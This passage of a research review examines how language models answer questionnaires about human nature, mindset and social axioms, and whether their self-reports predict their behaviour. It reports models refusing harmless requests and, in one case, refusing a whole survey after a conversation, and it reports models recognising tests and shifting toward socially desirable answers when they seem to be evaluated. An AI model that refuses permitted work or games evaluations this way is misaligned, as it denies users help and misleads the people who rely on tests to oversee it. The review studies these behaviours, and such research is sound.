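This pattern matches the base model's. It makes scores in the human range weak evidence of humanlike beliefs, though it does not prove that the base model was agreeing with everything. Meyer and colleagues found that habits of this kind dominate many models' questionnaire answers. As with Wrightsman's scale, separate averages for the positive and reversed items would show whether the base model had this habit.

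The post-trained model must have been responding to the content of the Safe statements. Three of the six items are reversed, so giving the same answer to all of them would produce a score of 2.5, and this model scored well below that. A low score on Alive is weaker evidence, because four of its five items run in the same direction and a model that disagreed with every statement would score only 1.6. A cautious conclusion is that Llama's post-training produced a model that gives definite and rather gloomy answers about safety. It remains uncertain whether those answers replaced a sunnier view or no settled view at all.

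Lopez-Sola and colleagues propose a better test, in which an open model answers the questionnaire after every stage of its post-training. Researchers could also train one copy of a model only on examples about being helpful and another only on examples about avoiding harm. If the harm-avoidance hypothesis is right, the Safe score should fall mainly in the second copy.

### What a prompt can change

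The same study tested how far a single sentence could shift the answers by telling each model that it was an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant, or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. In the AI agent and philosopher roles, the models answered the Primals Inventory much as they did with no prompt. Both accountant roles shifted the answers a little, and in the tax evasion role the models rated the world as less good and less safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused that role in all 173 recorded attempts, so the tax evasion result comes from the other seven models.

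The 42-question survey was more sensitive to these roles. Philosophers became more inclined to think that reality has a spiritual dimension, accountants came to favour hierarchical authority, and both kinds of accountant put human interests further ahead of the rest of nature. The paper infers that primal beliefs behave like stable dispositions, while the survey answers reflect the model's role. The difference might also come from the question format. A slight nudge can switch a model's answer when it favours two options about equally, but the same nudge may not change its answer on a six-point scale.

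A longer prompt, of 171 words, had more effect. It set out four ideas from contemplative traditions: mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and boundless care. It raised the average scores for Safe and Alive by 0.58 and 0.63 standard deviations, and it shifted more than half of the positions on the survey. It made models less likely to name evil as an innate human inclination or to see achievement as the purpose of life, and more likely to accept relative truth, a conscious natural world and determinism.

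The authors point out that these changes closely match the content of the prompt. A model that has just read about boundless care has an obvious cue for how to answer a question about whether people are innately evil, and it may be following that cue without having changed any assumption that would affect its other behaviour. To find out whether its assumptions changed, one would have to keep the prompt and ask about something more mundane, such as whether to lend money to a cousin who has been slow to repay past loans.

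### Conversations between copies of a model

The largest changes followed long conversations. Two copies of the same model exchanged 60 messages, starting with "Hello!", under a prompt that let them discuss anything. The researchers then put the whole conversation before each question. They did this with six models and five conversations per model for the Primals Inventory, and with one conversation per model for the longer survey.

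All four primal scores rose and moved closer to the human averages. The opening prompt alone raised the scores, and the conversations raised them further. On the longer survey, the models' answers shifted toward seeing morality and truth as relative, behaviour as determined and nature as conscious, and away from mechanistic explanations. The five largest shifts did not include views on whether people are innately good or whether they can change.

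Many of the conversations drifted into what Anthropic has called the "spiritual bliss" attractor, in which two chatbots exchange thanks, blessings and increasingly abstract mystical phrases. Of the 30 conversations that preceded the Primals Inventory, 21 ended this way. Primal scores rose after these 21, and most also rose after the other nine, so the mysticism can't be the only cause. A further model, Claude Haiku 4.5, answered all 42 survey questions when given them on their own but refused all 42 after a conversation. Its stated reason was that it should not pretend to be certain about contested matters.

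Other researchers have also found that long contexts change the beliefs that models state. The bleak scores in the main comparison come from models with no system prompt or prior conversation. Most people use chatbots with both, so the assumptions behind the advice they receive may differ noticeably from those averages.

### The link with safety

Lopez-Sola and colleagues also checked whether changes in worldview went together with safer behaviour. They used 300 harmful requests on subjects such as biology and chemistry, and 250 harmless requests that merely look harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). Both the tax-evader prompt and the contemplative prompt sharply increased the share of safe responses to the harmful requests. The tax-evader prompt did so largely by making models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, while the contemplative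 prompt only slightly increased refusals of harmless requests. Conversations between copies also made most models safer, especially conversations that ended in spiritual bliss.

The paper makes only cautious claims about the cause. The blissful conversations came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others mainly from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so the comparison is largely between different models. On DeepSeek, a long conversation about arithmetic also made harmful requests less likely to succeed. Of the 39 changes in worldview examined, a shift towards moral relativism correlated most strongly with safety, at 0.66, but with so many candidates a fairly high correlation can arise by chance. Moral relativism is in any case a view about moral standards, so a model could adopt it and still expect the friend who cheated once to cheat again.

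## Whether people can change: mindset and social-axiom scales

Psychologists use a three-statement questionnaire to measure whether someone believes that people's characters can change, but no published study appears to report how language models score on it. The nearest evidence comes from *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024), which scored six models on social axioms (general beliefs about how the social world works), and from research on the feedback that models give to students.

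### The three statements

Dweck and colleagues wrote separate three-statement questionnaires about intelligence, moral character and the person as a whole. One statement about intelligence reads "You can learn new things, but you can't really change your basic intelligence", and one about the whole person begins "Everyone is a certain kind of person". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree), and their ratings are averaged, so a higher score means a stronger incremental theory. Respondents who score 3.0 or below count as entity theorists, and those who score 4.0 or above count as incremental theorists. Researchers usually leave out the roughly 15 per cent who fall in between, and the rest divide about evenly between the two groups.

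Dweck and colleagues measured confidence in other people's morality with statements such as "I believe that most people are trustworthy". They found no significant relation between this confidence and either the intelligence or the morality score, though with only 32 people they could have missed a modest one. The result still suggests that the low trust scores Ni and colleagues reported for language models can't substitute for a measure of whether models think people can change.

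The questionnaires have had less technical scrutiny than their popularity might suggest. In *Implicit Theories of Personality Across Development*, Schleider and Schroder point out that answers to different statements agree closely partly because the statements are so similar. They knew of no study that had estimated how precisely the scales measure people at different points between the two theories.

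### From a belief about character to a punishment

Entity theorists infer more about a person from a single act than incremental theorists do. In one experiment that Dweck and colleagues review, participants considered acts such as risking one's life for another person, stealing a car and making one's bed in the morning. The two groups gave almost identical ratings of how good or bad the acts were, but entity theorists thought that the acts, including bed-making, revealed more about a person's moral character. They even drew stronger conclusions from an accident in which someone dropped a book from a window and nearly hit a passer-by.

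Entity theorists also expect behaviour to last. In another study, children watched a slide show about a new boy at school who lied about his background, tried to copy a neighbour's answers and took leftover material from someone else's project. Entity theorists leaned clearly towards predicting that he would be a troublemaker several years later, while incremental theorists gave answers in the middle of the scale. Entity theorists recommended "a lot" of punishment and incremental theorists a "medium amount".

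Studies of college students found the same pattern. Some students imagined that a long-term partner had left them without explanation, or that someone had stolen their notes before an important exam. Entity theorists expressed a much stronger desire to retaliate, while incremental theorists, though also upset, were more inclined to understand, forgive and educate the person responsible. In a mock-jury study, entity theorists were more likely than incremental theorists to choose retribution as the main purpose of prison, and less likely to choose rehabilitation.

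Dweck and colleagues argue that an entity theorist can consistently punish a thief rather than excuse him, because a fixed trait does not make any particular act unavoidable. Someone with a weak character can still resist temptation by willpower or by thinking of the consequences. Their argument also means that an entity theory does not logically require harshness. People who hold an entity theory tend to judge more harshly, but a language model might not share that tendency.

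Most of this evidence is correlational, so researchers also tried to change people's theories. They gave students a fictitious scientific article arguing either that character is fixed or that it can change. Students who read that character is fixed were more confident that a person with a given trait would show it in a new situation. Levy, Stroessner and Dweck, in *Stereotype Formation and Endorsement*, used the same technique and found that it affected how far people agreed with stereotypes. In another of their experiments, entity theorists formed more extreme judgements of groups they had never heard of, so they can't have learned those judgements from their culture. Neither experiment that used the fictitious articles measured punishment, so the evidence that the belief makes people more punitive is weaker than the evidence that it affects their predictions.

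### Whether a growth mindset helps the person who holds it

Growth mindset is well known largely for a different claim, that students who believe they can improve go on to achieve more. The evidence for this claim is mixed, and the effects are small. *Beyond intelligence* cites a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 273 studies, which found a correlation of 0.10 between growth mindset and academic achievement. That correlation accounts for 1 per cent of the differences in achievement between students.

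Two later meta-analyses of programmes that teach a growth mindset reached opposite conclusions. *Growth mindset and socioeconomic inequality in academic achievement across seventy-three PISA countries* compares them. Burnette and colleagues found an average gain in achievement of 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. They expected the effects of future programmes to range from slight harm (−0.08) to a moderate benefit (0.35). Macnamara and Burgoyne found an average gain of 0.05, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They attributed the apparent benefits to poor study design, flawed reporting and bias.

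The two analyses are easier to reconcile if the programmes help only some students. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, Burnette and colleagues' figure of 0.14 applies to well-run programmes and to the students researchers expected to benefit, such as those with low grades, while the figure for other students was 0.04. Macnamara and Burgoyne looked for such differences and found none. However, MDRC's *Using a Growth Mindset Intervention to Help Ninth-Graders*, an independent evaluation of one American programme, found that the programme raised average grades and reduced the proportion of students with failing grades. Taken together, these findings fit a small benefit for some students better than a large general effect or no effect.

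Outside school, belief in change may matter even less. *Your Personality does not Care Whether you Believe it Can Change* (2021) followed 1,339 young adults for about four months. Their personality traits changed over that time, but the changes were almost completely unrelated to whether they believed that personality can change. Four months is a short time, and the participants were all at an age when a lot else in life is changing. Incremental theorists may still be right that people change, even if believing it doesn't cause the change.

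These results concern people's own performance, so they don't contradict the studies of punishment, which concern how people judge others. Telling a struggling student that a new attitude will transform her grades overstates the evidence, so researchers evaluating a chatbot should not treat the most enthusiastic growth-mindset answer as the correct one.

### Social axioms in six models

The psychologists Kwok Leung and Michael Harris Bond, with colleagues in many countries, developed a survey of social axioms, which are beliefs about what the world is like, as distinct from values, which are beliefs about what is desirable. Their original scheme has five factors, or groups of statements that respondents tend to accept or reject together: social cynicism, reward for application, social complexity, fate control and religiosity. Ren and colleagues used a version published in 2012, which Leung,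 Bond and their colleagues evaluated in eleven countries and which splits fate control into two parts. The table shows averages and ranges calculated from Ren and colleagues' scores, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Axiom | What a high score means | Average of the six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social cynicism | People and institutions are self-serving | 3.3 | 2.7–4.0 |
| Reward for application | Effort pays off | 7.9 | 7.1–9.1 |
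| Social complexity | People's behaviour varies and problems have many solutions | 9.2 | 9.0–9.7 |
| Fate determinism | Fate decides what happens | 4.1 | 3.3–4.6 |
| Fate alterability | People can influence their fate | 4.6 | 3.6–5.2 |
| Religiosity | Religion is good for people | 6.5 | 6.3–6.7 |

Of the social-axiom scales, social cynicism is the closest to a view of human nature. Reward for application is related to an incremental theory but distinct from it, since someone can believe both that hard work leads to good results and that basic ability never changes. The two fate scales concern what happens to people more than what people are like.

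All six models rejected social cynicism on balance, which seems to conflict with the low trust that Ni and colleagues reported, but the two studies asked the models different questions. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo turn each statement into a question from a confused person seeking advice, so that "I dislike unpredictable situations" became "Should I dislike unpredictable situations?" Each model answered in at most 50 words, and GPT-4 Turbo rated the answer from 0 for a clear no to 10 for a clear yes. A human annotator compared 100 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 80 per cent of the time about which one leaned further towards yes.

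This method is closer to how people use chatbots, and it avoids the refusals that rating scales often provoked at the time. But it can turn a question about what people are like into a question about how to live. For example, the statement that powerful people exploit others might become the question "Should I assume that powerful people will exploit me?" A model could answer no because constant suspicion makes life miserable, and still predict exploitation in most of the cases a user described. Ren and colleagues found that a model could give inconsistent answers in the two formats.

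The differences between scales are more trustworthy than the differences between models. These models scored about 9 on social complexity and 3 on cynicism, whereas a model that simply tended to agree with statements would score high on every scale. The models differed much less from one another, and each answered each question only once, so the scores are only a limited test of the claim that distrust grows with capability. The six models came in three pairs, each with a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer. Cynicism was higher in the stronger model in the Llama 2 pair (3.3 against 2.7) and the Mistral pair (3.7 against 2.7), but slightly lower in the GPT pair (3.8 against 4.0). On a separate scale of belief that one person's gain is another's loss, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6.1 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 2.8, the lowest of the six.

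These models are now several generations old. Ren and colleagues also had no human scores in the same format, so we can't tell from their results whether the models were less cynical than people. The researchers suggest that the models resemble one another because the people who rated their answers in training had the same preferences.

### What models tell students about their ability

A teacher's feedback can convey an entity theory without stating one. *Leveraging LLMs to Assess Tutor Moves in Real-Life Dialogues* (2025) distinguishes praise for the person ("You are smart") from praise for the process ("I like how you worked hard") and notes that the latter works better. Telling a child she is smart treats intelligence as something she has, so if she fails next time, she may conclude that she doesn't have it.

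In *Mistakes Help Us Grow*, Handa, Clapper and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could write in the way that growth-mindset researchers recommend. They collected 100 unsupportive remarks from transcripts of American maths lessons for children of about ten, such as a teacher telling a child to erase everything and look at the problem again. Two experienced teachers with training in growth-mindset principles rewrote the remarks, and so did GPT-4. Its instructions included a guide to supportive language, which recommended acknowledging effort, asking about the pupil's thinking, working on the problem together and offering hope of improvement. GPT-4's version of the remark about erasing thanked the child for trying and suggested that they "gently erase" the answer and explore other approaches together. Handa and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make each of its replies more supportive,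 producing a second set.

They then showed the exchanges to 174 teachers and 1,006 students aged 13 to 15. Each participant saw four exchanges, one with an original remark, one with a teacher's rewrite and one from each GPT-4 set. Participants rated whether the teacher seemed to think that students can't really change how good they are at maths, whether a mistake in that class would be embarrassing and whether the teacher would treat students with respect. The students also chose between an easy extra-credit assignment and a hard one from which they might learn something new. The rewritten remarks did better than the originals on every measure. GPT-4's did slightly better than the teachers', and the set it had revised did best.

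This is good evidence that GPT-4 could express an incremental theory when given a guide, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 assumed without one. With a different guide, GPT-4 could presumably have written fluent remarks for a teacher who thought talent was everything. The study also measured impressions of a teacher rather than learning, although Handa and colleagues cite earlier work in which such impressions tracked students' results.

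Newer studies look at feedback that models write without such a guide. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed from each model. The models differed more in how well they recognised progress. Qwen2 72B, Mixtral 8x22B and Mistral Large did this best, with comments such as "The critical reflection is more thorough than the first design". Such comments fit an incremental theory because they compare a student's work with her earlier work. General praise such as "Well done" fits either theory, and when it appears in every reply, it may come from a habit of politeness unrelated to beliefs about ability.

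*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback on statistics exams. Students who lost marks received more comments about concepts and about how to manage their own learning, while those who answered correctly received more of what education researchers call "self" feedback, which includes praise. The comments to students who lost marks fit an incremental theory, since they tell struggling students what to work on. But a wrong answer also gives a tutor more to explain, whatever the tutor believes about talent. The feedback also varied substantially among students who had done equally well on the same task, which makes it even harder to infer a settled assumption from any single reply.

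A more informative experiment would give a model the same faulty answer twice, describing the student as gifted one time and weak the other. If the model advised the gifted student to try a harder method and the weak one to settle for an easier course, its advice would depend on a fixed view of their ability, even if both replies were warm.

### How to test models on the mindset scales

Researchers could already give language models the mindset questionnaires, but the original three statements would be a poor choice. They all express an entity theory, so a model that habitually agrees with statements would look like a convinced entity theorist. Dweck and colleagues ruled out this explanation for people because answers to their questionnaires on intelligence, morality and the world formed three separate groups, whereas habitual agreement would have made them rise and fall together. Researchers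 can't assume the same of models, since Meyer and colleagues found that response bias explains most of the differences between models on personality questionnaires. They also showed that one can manufacture a profile for a model by choosing which items to include.

Levy and colleagues describe an eight-item version of the scale that contains both entity and incremental statements. The incremental statements make the strong claim that anyone can change substantially, because people had agreed too readily with milder ones. With this wording, people who agreed with the incremental statements tended to reject the entity statements, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.86 across five studies.

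Having both kinds of statement makes it possible to detect habitual agreement, but only if researchers look beyond the total. The answers in the next table are invented for illustration. Three models each answer four entity statements and four incremental statements on the scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 6 (strongly disagree). If E is the average answer to the entity statements and I the average answer to the incremental statements, then, adapting the method of Meyer and colleagues,

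mindset score = 3.5 + (E − I) / 2

lean towards agreeing = 3.5 − (E + I) / 2

| Invented model | E | I | Mindset score | Lean towards agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Has no view either way | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Believes that character is fixed | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

With entity statements alone, a model that agrees with everything would score 2.0, the same as a model that treats character as fixed. With all eight statements, it would score 3.5, because it agrees both that people can't change and that they can. That score is the exact middle of the scale, so a researcher could mistake it for a moderate opinion, as with a zero on Wrightsman's scale.

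A usable score should also stay stable when the questions are repeated or reworded. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) shows how to test this more broadly, by also varying the instructions, the language and the answer labels. For a mindset scale, it would be important to reverse the numbering in half the runs, so that 6 means strong agreement. A model that favours low numbers whatever the question would then appear to agree with a statement in one half of the runs and disagree with it in the other.

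A perfectly stable score could still reflect a model's familiarity with the test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that models can often infer from an item's wording which trait it is meant to measure, and that larger models are better at this. When the items consisted of a scenario and a response to it, models identified the trait hardly better than chance. Growth mindset is well known in education, so a capable model's training data very likely included both the questionnaire and a lot of advice about which answer is preferable.

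Researchers should therefore pair the questionnaire with a matching advice task that never mentions whether people can change. They could adapt a scenario that Dweck and colleagues describe, so that a teacher asks what to do about a pupil who has not done an assigned classroom job, such as taking down some posters. In separate conversations, they could ask a model why the pupil failed to do the job, how likely he is to neglect it next month and how the teacher should respond. An entity theorist would tend to call him irresponsible, expect him to neglect the job again and recommend a punishment.

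The prediction is the most useful of the three answers because post-training may teach a model to recommend a kind conversation with any child, whatever it assumes about him. If the model recommends the conversation but puts the chance of a repeat at 90 per cent, it may still view his character as fixed. Researchers would first need to check that it doesn't just expect most children to forget their jobs.

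A second scenario, in which a pupil stays behind once to help tidy up, would distinguish an entity theory from cynicism. Entity theorists draw strong conclusions about character from good deeds as well as bad ones, so a model with an entity theory should predict that this pupil will be helpful again, whereas a cynical model would attribute his help to an ulterior motive. Researchers could then place one of the fictitious articles from the human experiments before the conversation and see whether the predictions about both pupils change.

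## Whether questionnaire answers predict what models do

Several research groups have paired questionnaires with matched tasks, mostly to study personality and altruism. Few have studied beliefs about other people this way. The existing results are still relevant, because if a model's answers about generosity poorly predict its choices, a low score on Wrightsman's scale may also be a poor predictor of its advice.

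### Three measures of altruism in 24 models

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, December 2025) compared three measures of altruism in 24 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

He adapted one measure from the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Quicker sorting under one pairing of categories suggests an association that the person might not admit to. Reaction times mean little for a language model, so Andric simply asked the models to sort 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" or "other-interest". If P is the share of words that a model sorts in a given way,

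altruism bias = P(positive word → other-interest) + P(negative word → self-interest) − 1

Random sorting scores 0 (0.5 + 0.5 − 1), and the maximum is 1. The models averaged 0.87. But the list included "altruistic" and "selfish", which can be sorted correctly just by knowing what the words mean, so a model that behaves ruthlessly could still score 1. Andric accepts that the test measures explicit associations between meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

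For the second measure, the models made forced choices in 17 scenarios, each repeated three times. For example, they had to advise a friend whether to keep $100 or donate it all, or whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. Andric allowed only two answers because, in a pilot study that offered a balanced third option, every model chose it every time. On average, the models chose the option that favoured others 65.6 per cent of the time, ranging from 47.9 per cent for Mistral Nemo to 85.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

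The third measure was a self-report, in which the models rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.65, which Andric converted to 77.5 per cent by calculating (5.65 − 1) / 6.

| Measures compared | Correlation across models | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word sorting and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word sorting and self-report | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
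| Self-report and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but 24 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. In a sample of this size, a correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be significant, and Andric notes that he could not reliably detect one below about 0.50. If the true correlation between self-report and choices were 0.36, a study like his would miss it more than half the time, and he would need nearly 60 models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. His conclusion that what models say about their values "does not predict what they will do" is therefore stronger than his data support.

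The result also depends heavily on individual models. In a recalculation from Andric's scores, leaving out GPT-OSS-120B lowers the correlation between self-report and choices from 0.36 to about 0.24. Leaving out Grok 4 Fast instead raises it to about 0.44, which would be statistically significant.

Andric puts more weight on the gap of 11.9 percentage points between the average self-report and the average choice. The self-report was more than five points higher in 18 of the 24 models, and for Grok 4 Fast it was 89 per cent, against 56 per cent for choices. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two percentages measure different things. A model can agree strongly with a statement about encouraging small favours without predicting that it will choose the altruistic option in some fixed share of cases. One scenario asks whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and waiting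 may just be sensible advice. Habitual agreement could also inflate the self-reports. Only three of the 15 statements are reversed, so a model that answered 7 to everything would score 80 per cent.

### Answers that look good

Another possible reason for the gap is social desirability bias. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and other models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied the number of items per prompt. When GPT-4 saw 20 items at once instead of one, its answers moved towards the socially desirable end of all five personality traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile. GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale.

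The likely explanation is that GPT-4 recognised the test. One statement about worrying could come from any conversation, but 20 such statements in a row look like a personality questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the questionnaire from five items with over 90 per cent accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test, its answers became more socially desirable even if it saw only one item, so prompt length cannot fully explain the shift. Rewording all the items in reverse cut the shift to 0.54 standard deviations, which suggests that a habit of agreeing explains only part of it.

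Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on current models. In the closest study, *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented characters and filled in a personality questionnaire twice as each character, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On rating scales, the answers meant to impress were more attractive than the honest ones for every model on every trait (45 comparisons). When the models instead had to choose between two statements that were about equally attractive, only four of the 45 differences remained significant.

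These models evidently know which answers look good. But they were instructed to make a good impression, so the experiment can't show how often they try to do so unprompted. Newer systems still seem to notice tests. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), AI characters working through a series of scenarios often remarked on being evaluated, and one called the series a "lightning round". However, each character completed the series only once, in a single conversation.

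The answer that looks good is less obvious on a questionnaire about human nature. Agreeing that most people are honest might seem kind or naive. Researchers could find out by giving a model Wrightsman's statements one at a time and then 20 at a time. If its trust score is higher with 20 at a time, the model probably treats trust as the attractive answer.

### The case for questionnaires

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues are more optimistic in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). Their study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, concludes that personality scores can be reliable and valid in larger models with instruction tuning (post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions).

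The researchers tested 18 models. They needed many sets of answers from each model to see whether scores varied together in a meaningful way, so they combined 50 short biographies (containing details such as a liking for remodelling homes) with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options. They treated the resulting 1,250 versions of the questionnaire much as a psychologist would treat 1,250 people.

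They then checked whether answers about the same trait agreed with one another, and whether a 300-item questionnaire gave similar results to a separate 44-item one. The average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait was 0.90 in GPT-4o and about zero in the base versions of Llama 2. They also looked for links known from studies of people, such as lower aggression in more agreeable respondents, and found them in most of the larger instruction-tuned models. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) likewise reports better validity in newer GPT and Llama models than in their predecessors.

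These checks compared questionnaires only with other questionnaires, so Serapio-García and colleagues also had four models write social media posts. They used 2,250 prompts, each describing a character with a trait at one of nine levels, from extremely low to extremely high. The model answered the questionnaire and wrote posts as that character, and separate software estimated the character's personality from the posts. The questionnaire scores and the estimates correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

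This is good evidence that a model can play a character consistently in two kinds of text. A prompt describing an extremely anxious person produces anxious answers and anxious posts. But the correlation compares characters played by the same model, so it doesn't show that a model's score with no assigned character predicts how that model differs from others. Writing posts in character is also close to describing oneself. In a task less like self-description, Han and colleagues found that persona prompts barely affected how often models gave way to a user's opinion. They also examined links between traits and behaviour in 12 instruction-tuned models without personas. About 24 per cent of the links were significant, and 52 per cent of those ran in the direction expected from people, where chance would give 50 per cent.

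### Better questions and better tasks

One objection to such negative results is that human personality traits may be the wrong way to describe a chatbot. Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) by writing 300 questionnaire items about things chatbots do, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers or refusing ambiguous requests. The answers formed five highly consistent scales. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts. Across the 25 models, the average correlation between self-reports and these ratings was only 0.09.

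The human raters and a panel of AI judges agreed with each other much better (0.51), so the ratings were not just noise. On caution, where the raters' judgements were most reliable, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The new questionnaire gave reliable scores, but they were not valid measures of most of what it was designed to assess.

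In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) came closer to everyday use by comparing models' self-reports with the advice they give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas, then asked 25 models how much they agreed with each statement and what a user should do in each dilemma. For this comparison they kept only dilemmas on which human respondents disagreed, since a model may reasonably depart from its general tendency when one option is plainly better. All the models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

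As in Andric's study, a rating scale is hard to compare directly with a percentage of choices. But self-reports also often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice, and comparing models in this way doesn't require the two scales to match.

More specific questions can help. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, point out that even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, a standard by which Andric's 0.36 would be respectable. They asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular task, such as turning over cards in a gambling game, and then gave them the task. Broad personality scores predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour. When the specific questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models'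 answers correlated with their behaviour at about 0.40 on average across three tasks, similar to the correlation between people's intentions and behaviour.

When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between their answers and their behaviour. The correlation fell most for giving way to a user's opinion, from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' self-reports on this task stayed fairly similar between conversations, but their behaviour changed more, so having the earlier answers in view seems to have affected what they did next. Most of the link remained for honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy (0.53, down from 0.67).

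These correlations are hard to compare because the studies did not all compare the same things.

| Study | What differs between data points | What the self-report should predict | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andric | The model | Forced choices | 0.36 |
| Contreras | The model | Human ratings of replies | 0.09 |
| Serapio-García and colleagues | The character a model plays | Personality in written posts | 0.67 |
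| Kocielnik and colleagues | Settings and system prompts for one model | Behaviour in the same conversation | About 0.40 |

Predicting which of two chatbots will give more trusting advice requires a correlation between models, and those correlations are the low ones in the table. The results from Serapio-García and colleagues are more encouraging for predicting whether a system prompt about human goodness will change a chatbot's posts.

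Questionnaire answers can also reflect a real change in behaviour when training has instilled a belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* describes ten models trained on brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Some reactions came from the viewpoint of someone who believes they are incapable, and others from the opposite viewpoint. Among the models chosen for behavioural tests, those trained on the "incapable" reactions replied "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite ones, even to factual questions they could answer correctly. The training also shifted these models' questionnaire answers and their judgements of other people, including a character absent from the training text. Before the training, though, no belief had dominated the models' answers across the different kinds of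 question, so an ordinary model may have no belief coherent enough for a questionnaire to find.

### How stated beliefs drift

Even a valid score might not last through a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (November 2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues asked models for their positions, had them discuss or read something, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debating moral dilemmas and safety questions with a model that took the other side, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet had changed 24.9 per cent.

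These percentages measure switches between two options, and a model that is nearly undecided can switch after a small nudge. But the changes were not all small, as GPT-5's agreement moved an average of 29 points from its starting position on a scale from 0 to 100.

A model's stated views can drift even when nobody argues with it. Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent of its stated political positions after reading long texts by or about political figures and movements. Blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question did not consistently reduce the changes, so a text's general outlook may matter more than its facts. Searching the web and writing a report had less effect, perhaps because the models kept only short extracts of what they found.

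Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which their choice of tool or action implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6 per cent of cases after the debates. In longer persuasive conversations, the models' stated positions changed mostly early on, while their actions kept changing for longer. A questionnaire given partway through could therefore miss later changes in behaviour.

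The study did not cover human nature, but the same thing could plausibly happen there. A user might spend an hour describing how one friend after another has cheated him, and then ask whether to trust a new business partner. If the model has become more suspicious of people in general, its score from a fresh conversation will be out of date. The stories would justify some extra caution if they show that the user chooses his friends badly, but they are poor evidence about a partner he met in some other way.

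### What one score can support

A single score shows how a model answers one questionnaire under particular conditions. If the result holds up when researchers reword the items and check whether the model tends to agree with statements regardless of content, they can use it to detect when a new version of the model answers differently, or to choose which assumptions to investigate further. The score alone does not show that a chatbot will advise people to distrust one another, or that one chatbot will give more cynical advice than another.

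Most of the evidence against questionnaires concerns models' descriptions of themselves, and beliefs about other people might work differently. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models and model variants to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test from short descriptions of the situations. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was only 0.04. When asked instead how capable AI agents in general would behave, the models gave less flattering answers, which predicted each model's own behaviour better (0.16). Models seem to describe AI systems in general more accurately than themselves. Agreeing that most people are honest takes no self-knowledge, so models' poor self-knowledge may not affect how well Wrightsman's scale predicts their behaviour.

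There is less evidence on whether a model acts on what it says about someone else. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) gives an example from a trust game. A model calls the other player trustworthy but sends no money, to protect its remaining $10 in case the player behaves differently in the last round. A cautious person might do the same, and one example can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a model can call someone trustworthy and still decide not to trust them.

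Answer format may also matter. *AuAu* (2026), a study of authoritarian attitudes in 14 models, found that multiple-choice answers had almost no correlation with behaviour in a more realistic setting (0.01), while open-ended answers to psychological questions had a much stronger one (0.65). Both figures are very uncertain because the study covered so few models, and the plausible range for the second is 0.02 to 0.91. Still, researchers could easily ask models to describe in their own words what most people are like, and compare the results with their rating-scale answers.

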